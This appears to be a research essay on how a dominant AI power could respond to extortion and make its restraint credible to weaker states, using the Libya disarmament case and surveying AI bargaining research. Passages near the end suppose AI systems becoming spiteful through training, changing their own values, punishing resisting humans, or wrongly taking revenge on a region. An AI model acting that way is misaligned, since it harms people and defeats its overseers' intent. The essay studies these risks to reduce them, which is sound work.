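The dominant power can prevent threats instead of bargaining over them if it removes the means of destruction before anyone relies on them, and if those who lose the means cannot retaliate. If a supplier refuses to sell the forty people the DNA they need, they have nothing to threaten with, and the country does not need to know what they want or how determined they are. The background check takes an hour of an honest researcher's time. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet, are the best candidate for this kind of control.

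A state that sees its weapons as protection is a different case. An order to disarm is itself a demand backed by a threat, and the state may value its weapons almost as much as its survival. It may also already be able to do harm. If a preventive war carried a 10 per cent chance of the state's artillery doing damage of 500, the expected loss from the war would rise from 40 to 90. The power would then have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the state had a secret programme before attacking. North Korea's artillery gave it this kind of protection while it was still developing a nuclear bomb.

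Once a group has finished its first vials, a country can no longer stop it quietly. If the group learns that inspectors will visit every laboratory in the country next month, it has to make its demand now or lose its chance. The country may still prefer an early crisis involving six vials to a later one involving six hundred, but it will have to deal with the demand.

Inspections can help a state and a dominant power avoid an early fight, because the power can deter arming that both can see. But the state must first let in inspectors, who will learn where its most valuable targets are.

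## Restraint and guarantees toward weaker actors

A weaker state that admits inspectors has to trust the dominant power not to bomb what they find, and it may have little reason to. The dominant power could remove the state's government within days, and perhaps only a few warheads or a stock of a dangerous pathogen deter it from doing so. If the state threatens to use these weapons against an invader, the dominant power may call this blackmail, but the state is demanding only that it not be attacked.

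A dominant AI power could remove a weaker state's need for destructive capabilities by promising not to attack it, but the state would have to believe that promise even after giving up its means of resisting.

### Why strength makes promises harder to believe

Suppose the power orders a weak state to disarm and threatens a punishment that would cost the state 100. Disarming costs it 10. Let p be the chance of punishment if the state refuses, and q the chance of punishment even if it obeys. Obeying is better only if

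10 + 100q < 100p, that is, if p − q > 10%.

With a moderately strong power, p might be 50 per cent and q 10 per cent, so the state obeys. With an overwhelmingly strong one, p might be 95 per cent and q 90 per cent, so the state refuses, even though the power will almost certainly carry out its threat.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that power tends to make a state more likely to punish a target that refuses its demands, but also more likely to make new demands of a target that complies, because a strong state can win a later war more easily. They think a reputation for restraint can make new demands less likely without making punishment for refusal less likely.

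They tested this in March 2018 on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each person read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. If Washington refused, China would harass American forces in the region. The researchers randomly varied which country was stronger there, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents rated the threat and the promise on five-point scales, and chose one of four responses ranging from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

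| Change in the story | Belief in the threat | Belief in the promise | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier deal | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Strength therefore made China's promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat by more, and on balance respondents became less willing to resist. The typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, so strength could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already believable, extra power might hurt the state making it more than it helps. A dominant AI power's threats would probably already be believable, though the experiment did not test such a case. The respondents were also citizens of a superpower imagining pressure on its forces, and a ruler who expects to die after disarming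 may care much more about the promise.

Sechser thinks a weak state fights partly to discourage later demands, but Cebul and colleagues think it resists because it expects more demands whatever it does. If they are right, a believable promise not to make further demands could remove its reason to resist.

### Libya's bargain

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, lost power in 2011 after Western countries intervened in the country's civil war.

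According to Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us* (2025), Libya's nuclear programme began in 1970 as a bid for prestige and a counter to Israel's arsenal. It became a way to deter the United States after American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 and hit one of Gaddafi's homes. The United States was responding to the bombing of a Berlin nightclub by Libyan-backed terrorists, so Gaddafi had helped create the danger he feared.

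For the next twelve years the United States wanted Gaddafi out of power, and no concession on weapons could have satisfied it. After it dropped that aim, it still had to convince him of the change. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies: the coercer has other demands, someone else may do the punishing, or the concession reveals new offences. The United States and Britain dealt with all three. They tied United Nations sanctions to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, and American sanctions to the weapons, so that Libya could settle one dispute at a time. They hid the 2003 talks from Israel and from hardliners in Washington. When they seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya that October, they told the Libyans privately. Gaddafi's son later said that this discretion had reassured his father that they were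 not looking for an excuse to attack.

The invasion of Iraq made American threats more believable, and the Bush administration credited it with frightening Gaddafi into the deal. But the capture of Saddam Hussein by American troops briefly made a deal less likely. When the news came on 14 December, Gaddafi tried to postpone his announcement. He went ahead on 19 December, after the British prime minister, Tony Blair, phoned to reassure him.

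Libya asked for a security guarantee but did not get one, according to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. It did get relief from most American sanctions and, in 2006, full diplomatic relations. Britain and Libya also signed a joint letter that year in which each promised not to use force against the other. Five years later, the United States and Britain joined the campaign that helped topple Gaddafi. The 2003 bargain hardly came up when Washington debated whether to intervene. President Obama's senior advisers argued mainly about an imminent massacre, and the nuclear issue arose only when he asked junior staff for their views.

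### What other states can learn from Libya

The case is good evidence that a promise can fail even if no one lied. Bush and Blair may have meant what they said in 2003, but by 2011 other people were in office and faced a different emergency. A weak state therefore has to judge future governments as well as the one it is negotiating with.

It is much less clear that keeping the programme would have saved Gaddafi. Libya never had a nuclear warhead, as the Arms Control Association noted in 2018, and it had struggled to assemble the equipment it bought. It might have built a bomb by 2011, failed again, or been attacked for trying. A bomb would not have prevented the uprising, though it might have kept foreign aircraft away. According to his son, Gaddafi had worried that Western powers might support a revolt once he disarmed.

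Gaddafi's fall also cannot explain why North Korea built a bomb. The Asia Foundation's *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* (2011) points out that Pyongyang had already rejected Libya's example and tested a weapon in 2006, while Gaddafi was still in power. During the intervention, North Korea's foreign ministry called the Libyan deal an "invasion tactic" (PRI, 2011). The ministry may have believed this, but the argument also suited a government that had no intention of disarming.

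Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson from Libya, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. Yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, so Libya's fate had not ruled out an agreement. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018 and has attacked Iran twice since, which gives a government considering disarmament today more recent reasons for doubt than what happened to Libya.

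### What a leading AI country could offer

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. They see two special obstacles. A penalty that matters today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. As the country's power grows, a restrained government may also turn aggressive or lose office to an aggressive one.

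In their model, a rival that foresees the second danger refrains from preventive war only if the chance of a government turning aggressive is no greater than the loss from that war divided by the loss from being overrun. If those losses are 20 and 100, the limit is 20 per cent. If each new government has a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 23 per cent, which is over the limit.

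Simply spending money to show good faith does not work in the model. An aggressive country gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it would spend the money too, wait, and then attack. The country has to stand to lose something if it breaks its word, or make itself unable to break it. These are the main options:

| Option | What it would show | How others could check | Main cost or weakness |
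|---|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Present aims, and any change in them | Compare words with conduct over time | Talk is cheap |
| Leaders with a record of restraint | That those in charge respect other states' independence | Read their past statements and decisions | They may change or leave |
| Rules that make AI systems respect sovereignty | That the country's AI would refuse to help overrun others | Read the rules, test the models | Training can fail, and owners can undo it |
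| Chips that block dangerous abilities | That the AI could not help with some weapons | Inspect chips and search for secret data centres | Years of development, and lost civilian research |
| More oversight by Congress of secret weapons and first strikes | That one leader could not attack alone | Read the law | Slower action, and hints of new weapons |
| Valuable assets held abroad | That an attack would be expensive | Count the assets | The country might seize them back |
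| Weapons that fire only at an attacker | That they cannot start a war | Inspect them and look for others | A deceived weapon may not fire in defence |
| Automatic loss of key assets after a first strike | That aggression would bring its own punishment | Inspect the trigger | A false alarm could disable the country |

Legal limits are the most familiar of these measures, but they need careful drafting. One American bill required consultation over combat expected to last more than a week, but an AI-assisted attack might be shorter. The last three options are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them now.

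Assets held abroad are the guarantee with the clearest logic. The country that owns them must expect to lose more than it would gain by attacking. It also must not get them back on a fixed date, or it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the country keep AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them as soon as an attack began.

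They are thinking mainly of powerful rivals, which the power might forfeit almost anything to defeat. Defeating a small, poor state is worth less. In the earlier example, the power gained 30 by overthrowing a hostile regime, so the prospect of forfeiting a deposit of chips worth more than 30 would remove the temptation. However, one deposit could not protect twenty such states, because the power would have nothing left to forfeit after attacking the first.

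Weapons that can't fire first would reassure a nervous government, but they could not destroy the forty people's laboratory before a release. A narrower limit, such as a missile that switches itself off over a particular country, is easier to build and check because the missile only has to detect its location. A weapon that can't fire first has to determine who started a war.

### Guarantees and shared benefits

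A written guarantee is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Ukraine received assurances when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. President Kennedy's 1962 pledge not to invade Cuba was more successful. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, cites evidence that Khrushchev was ready to withdraw his missiles in return for that pledge, even without the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey. The United States kept its word for the rest of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union could have responded if it had not, whereas a dominant power would have no such rival.

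The weak state might therefore need to keep some protection of its own. Pauly's brief *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* treats disarmament as a demand that can undermine deterrence, and suggests limits on conventional forces as reassurance. Letting the state keep its warheads may be tolerable if they are secure, but letting it keep a contagious germ is more dangerous because the germ could leak. A power might offer air defences to replace the germ, though the state would ask whether they could stop a power so far ahead of it.

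Sharing the benefits of AI would give a frightened state a larger stake in peace. Patell and Guest mention progress against disease, which would benefit rivals too. The power can suddenly cut off access to a model running on its own computers, so sharing that access gives it leverage and gives the state little security. Vaccine factories and air filters remain useful after a quarrel. They would also protect people in poorer countries whom an extortionist might otherwise threaten.

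### Telling fear from greed

One objection is that a predatory state can pretend to be frightened, and another is that more states may want nuclear weapons if having them brings guarantees, factories and respect. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is meant to serve the United States by making war less likely, not to reward its enemies. They also warn that a country able to bind itself may face pressure to make unreasonable commitments. They would use such binding methods only to meet reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

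One way to tell the two apart is to see whether a concession removes the reason for the threat. Pauly borrows political scientist Kenneth Oye's distinction between an extortionist, who threatens "Do X or else I'll do Y", and someone who explains that if you do X, he will have no need to do Y. Turkey's 2016 bargain with the European Union was extortion, but it also partly fit the second description. Turkey's president threatened to send refugees to Europe, and the Union paid billions of euros towards their care in Turkey, which reduced the reason to send them. Paying a cash ransom to a group that keeps its pathogen does not reduce the group's reason to threaten its use.

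The power could also test why a state holds its weapon by offering protection in exchange for it. Suppose two states each value their weapon at 40, one because it prevents an invasion and the other because it brings in payments. The power offers each of them shared benefits worth 10 and a guarantee against invasion. If the frightened state thinks the guarantee is 90 per cent reliable, it values the offer at 36 + 10 = 46 and accepts. The predatory state values the guarantee at perhaps 5, so the offer is worth only 15 to it and it refuses. But if the frightened state thinks the guarantee is only 50 per cent reliable, it values the offer at 20 + 10 = 30 and also refuses. A refusal is therefore evidence of greed only if the state believed the guarantee, and the strongest power has the most difficulty making its guarantees believable.

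Many states will be both frightened and predatory. Gaddafi feared an American attack and also sponsored terrorism. The dominant power may do better to judge each demand separately. For example, it could promise not to invade a state as long as that state doesn't attack others, while refusing its demands for money. Acting in stages would limit the loss if the dominant power misjudged a state's motives.

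Groups can want safety too. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller, which found that armed groups attacked civilians less after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to them, but that attacks returned to their earlier level when the court did not lift the indictments. The forty people might likewise give up their vials for an amnesty they trusted. An amnesty for making the pathogen would reward them much less than freeing their founder would, because it would only spare them a punishment they would not have faced if they had never made it.

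## Whether bargaining research matters if one AI power dominates

Offering the forty people amnesty would be a form of bargaining, and a dominant power might let an AI decide whether to do it. A few researchers study how AI systems should make such decisions. They mostly consider two AIs of similar strength, which could do enormous damage by fighting each other. If one power dominates, such a fight can't happen, so the research may no longer seem useful.

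### Why one dominant power might mean less conflict

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research agenda, Clifton doubts that established dominance straightforwardly makes conflict less likely, and cites an old debate among international relations scholars. In 1964 Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers was more stable, while Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that a world with many was. Clifton leaves open which distribution of power carries the least risk of catastrophe.

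Clifton also counts extortion as a failure of cooperation. Dominance is less effective at preventing extortion than at preventing war between equals, because the forty people can hurt a dominant power without defeating it.

### When research on conflict can help

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, give two conditions that must both hold:

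- Highly capable AIs do not always avoid conflict, even though it is costly.
- Aligning an AI with its overseers, so that it tries to do what they want, is either not sufficient to prevent conflicts they would reject on reflection, or not necessary for reducing the risk.

Two very capable AIs might avoid most fights. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how they could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need for a deal. An AI could then prove how willing it was to fight without revealing a secret weakness. If forty people threaten a country with a pathogen, they can't send copies of themselves, so the country has to guess how likely they are to release it. Harmful mistakes are therefore harder to avoid when the threat comes from a weak group of humans than when it comes from another superintelligence.

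Clifton expects some conflicts even between AIs that can prove anything they like, because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. The same problem arises if a group sets its timer before it hears of the country's policy. Clifton also cites competitive pressure as a reason to expect conflict, but this applies less to a dominant power. An AI racing a close rival may not have time to build a more transparent successor, but one with a long lead probably does.

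So capable AIs would sometimes fail to avoid conflict with weak threateners, but bargaining research would not always have helped. In the earlier example, a power that correctly puts the risk of attack at 2 per cent should refuse the demand under any theory of bargaining, even though it will be attacked in one case out of fifty.

It is harder to judge whether alignment is enough. Ministers with an aligned superintelligent adviser could ask it about each demand, but Clifton and colleagues describe several ways this could still go wrong. The government might commit itself to a system that handles promises and secrets badly, or the AI might unintentionally distort what its overseers want. A catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the AI's misunderstandings. If the pathogen killed the ministers, for example, the AI might wrongly conclude that they would have wanted revenge on the group's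 home region.

If alignment fails, research might still make the AI less inclined to fight. Clifton warns that training can reward spite when it selects the AIs that do best relative to their opponents. An AI that gives up 10 points to make its opponent lose 30 lowers its own score but is more likely to win. If such an AI became the dominant power, the weaker actors facing it would include most of humanity, and it might punish them for resisting even when it gained nothing by doing so. Changing the training early could matter a great deal to them.

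### Reasons to continue the research

A power may fix its policy on threats before it understands them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity, so nobody is left to let the AI adopt a surrogate goal, which would draw later threats away from what it cares about. The developers could have prevented this by allowing the AI to adopt such a goal if there were no humans left to ask. A government could make a similar mistake if it built a policy of never giving in to threats into a system that nobody can overrule, and later discovered that many threateners had never heard of the policy and so weren't deterred by it.

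A dominant power has no close rival to hurry it, so it may be able to wait to adopt rules for responding to threats, or adopt rules that it can later revoke. But threateners will take a refusal less seriously if the power can revoke it. The power may also have chosen its rules while it was still racing for the lead, when it was most rushed.

The weaker side may also be human and irrational. A policy that works against a calculating AI could be disastrous against a leader who would rather die than back down in front of his followers. Clifton's 2020 agenda recommends studying how people behave in strategic dealings with AI systems, instead of assuming that they maximise their gains. Such research could be useful even if a superintelligence would understand people better than any researcher does, because it would have no record of a cult threatening a superintelligence, and weaker AIs might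 have to handle the first few demands.

Finally, the harm could be extreme even if threateners rarely carry out their threats. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 is as bad on average as a guaranteed loss of 1,000. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to reduce risks of astronomical suffering. If an AI cares about suffering, threateners have a reason to threaten to cause it. However, severity is an equally good argument for vaccines and air filters, and it doesn't show that bargaining research would reduce the risk.

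### Reasons to stop

The strongest reason for doubt is that a superhuman AI might not need bargaining research. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a very capable AI might want to change its own goals to bargain better and resist blackmail. If so, it might adopt a surrogate goal or a policy of refusing to give in to threats without being taught to.

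DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely", because general progress in AI may not make models reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda reports that models mostly reasoned poorly about the subject even when researchers gave them plenty of background. That evidence is anecdotal, and better models could soon make it outdated. A more lasting reply is that the AI must be free to act on its conclusions. An AI that may not change its values can't do what Miller and colleagues expect, and its developers may have good reasons for that restriction. Miller and colleagues also think the same motive could make an AI better at blackmailing others, so a rogue agent might get better at blackmail too.

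Defence or prevention might also remove the problem. A country with clean indoor air and strict controls on DNA orders would seldom need a policy on extortion with pathogens. Bargaining research would still be useful against nuclear states. Against other threateners, it would be useful mainly until the defences were in place, so it would have to be ready early.

The most dangerous actors may make no demands, which would limit how much bargaining research can help. In the earlier example of twenty groups with a pathogen, the two that wanted mass death accounted for just over half of the expected attacks. But the other eighteen accounted for nearly half, which is still a great deal, and no other measure is certain to deal with those attacks.

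### Which research carries over

Research on AI bargaining covers several subjects, and they differ greatly in how much they would help a dominant power:

| Subject | Use to a dominant power | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| When to refuse threats and when to pay | High | Some threateners never learn the policy |
| How to make restraint believable | High | Nobody can punish the power for breaking its word |
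| How people behave under threat | High | Few real cases to study |
| How to keep AIs from becoming spiteful | Fair, and high if the power is itself an AI | Training may produce spite unnoticed |
| Surrogate goals | Limited | The weaker side can't check the AI |
| How equals can settle disputes | Low | The power has no equal |

Research on threat policy has to consider what each side should be able to see. A power that watches a group closely may find the group's timer before the timer is ready. But Clifton's 2020 agenda points out that a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Close surveillance therefore also gives the group more reason to commit itself to a threat, because the power can see it do so.

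The dominant power could refuse to read threats. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the option of closing an information channel so that the other side can't gain by committing first. If everyone knew that the country never read ransom messages, the forty people would have little reason to send one, but the country would also lose its week of warning.

A dominant power could also make binding threats harder to arrange. Clifton notes that the law typically doesn't let a threatener publicly ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. A power that set the rules for AI agents could similarly forbid them to enter contracts that penalize them for not carrying out threats, although a rogue agent would ignore the ban.

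Believable restraint may be more valuable in a near-unipolar world than among equals, since a weak state has no other way to make the dominant power keep its word. Others can verify the commitments in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* only afterwards, so these commitments suit small steps such as withdrawing aircraft from a border, but not a promise never to invade, because the weak state would discover the breach only when the invasion began.

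Methods for settling disputes between equals are much less useful when one power dominates. Clifton's agenda describes two countries that could fight over a territory but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a real war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 30 to each on average and the simulation is worth 50, so both gain by avoiding the war. If one country has a 99 per cent chance of winning, the simulation is worth only 1 to the other, barely more than surrender.

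A simulated epidemic would not help the forty people, because their leverage comes entirely from the harm a real one would cause. Releasing the pathogen would not free their founder, so there is no victory to simulate.

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model of bargaining is more flexible than this example. Its two AIs can make partial commitments, learn about each other's commitments, and gain new abilities over time. But the model leaves out reputation, private information and the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information to change which measures against AI conflict look most promising. It might change them for a dominant power, because the power may not know whether a threatener has a weapon. Reputation also matters more for a dominant power, because it expects other threateners to be watching.

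### What researchers are working on

None of the current research programmes is mainly about a dominant power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes two agendas that cover most of its work, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the "personas" of language models, which are bundles of traits that tend to appear together. The page still calls the 2020 agenda influential. According to the center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the persona work is narrowing to malevolent traits. The center's description of that agenda mentions spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, the traits weaker actors would have most reason to fear in a dominant AI.

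Work on safe Pareto improvements has become more practical. In February 2026 the center held a workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely. It has since begun testing whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements, and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about them. The March seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), "Cooperative Commitments without Compromise", covered the same subject. Much of this work could help with threats against a dominant AI, but the researchers focus mainly on conflict between AIs and give little attention to threats from humans.

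The field is also tiny. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, a notice for the center's online course, estimates that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers is working on safe Pareto improvements. The center said in the summer that its very limited capacity was holding the work back. One person studying human threateners would therefore be a noticeable addition.

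### How to estimate the value

The value of the research, for a world with one dominant power, is roughly a product of four factors:

value = chance of such a world × chance of a serious threat in it × average loss from the threat × share of the loss that research could prevent.

The available evidence on the chance of a near-unipolar world is mixed. In one illustration by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the chance of a single winner is at least 92 per cent if a second AI lags the first by months while attack and defence take days. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reviewer is about 70 per cent confident that a proposed plan for managing AI, which includes a near-total pause around 2035, would produce many roughly equal AIs. Neither figure measures the chance of a near-unipolar world, because a single winner might go on to become a singleton and the reviewer's figure assumes that governments adopt the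 plan.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. The loss is an average over all serious threats, including those that nobody carries out:

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near-unipolar world | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a serious threat in it | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average loss from the threat, in deaths | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that research could prevent | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
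| Expected deaths prevented | 0.5 | 300 | 24,000 |

The high result is 48,000 times the low one. That ratio overstates the uncertainty, because the factors are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but even the middle column could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The share that research could prevent is the hardest factor to estimate, so it helps to break it down further. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the power's AI would not find a good policy by itself and a 20 per cent chance that its developers would use the research, and that using it would halve the loss. Multiplying these gives the 1 per cent in the middle column. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is 99 per cent likely to find the policy unaided would replace the 10 per cent with 1 per cent, which reduces the expected benefit from 300 deaths prevented to 30. Defences that stopped nine attacks in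 ten would reduce the benefit by about the same amount.

The share could even be negative. Clifton warns that making commitments more believable may lead actors to bind themselves to threats more often. Research published to benefit a dominant power could then help those who threaten it.

Actors who make no demands don't affect this product, which counts only losses from threats, but they matter when choosing between bargaining research and other measures. If extortionists cause about half of all attacks, and all attacks are equally harmful, research that prevents 1 per cent of the harm from extortion does about as much good as air filters that prevent 0.5 per cent of the harm from all attacks. The filters would also reduce ordinary disease, and they would work whether or not anyone dominated the world. But a few researchers cost far less than filters for every building, so the research could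 be worth funding even if its effect were much smaller.
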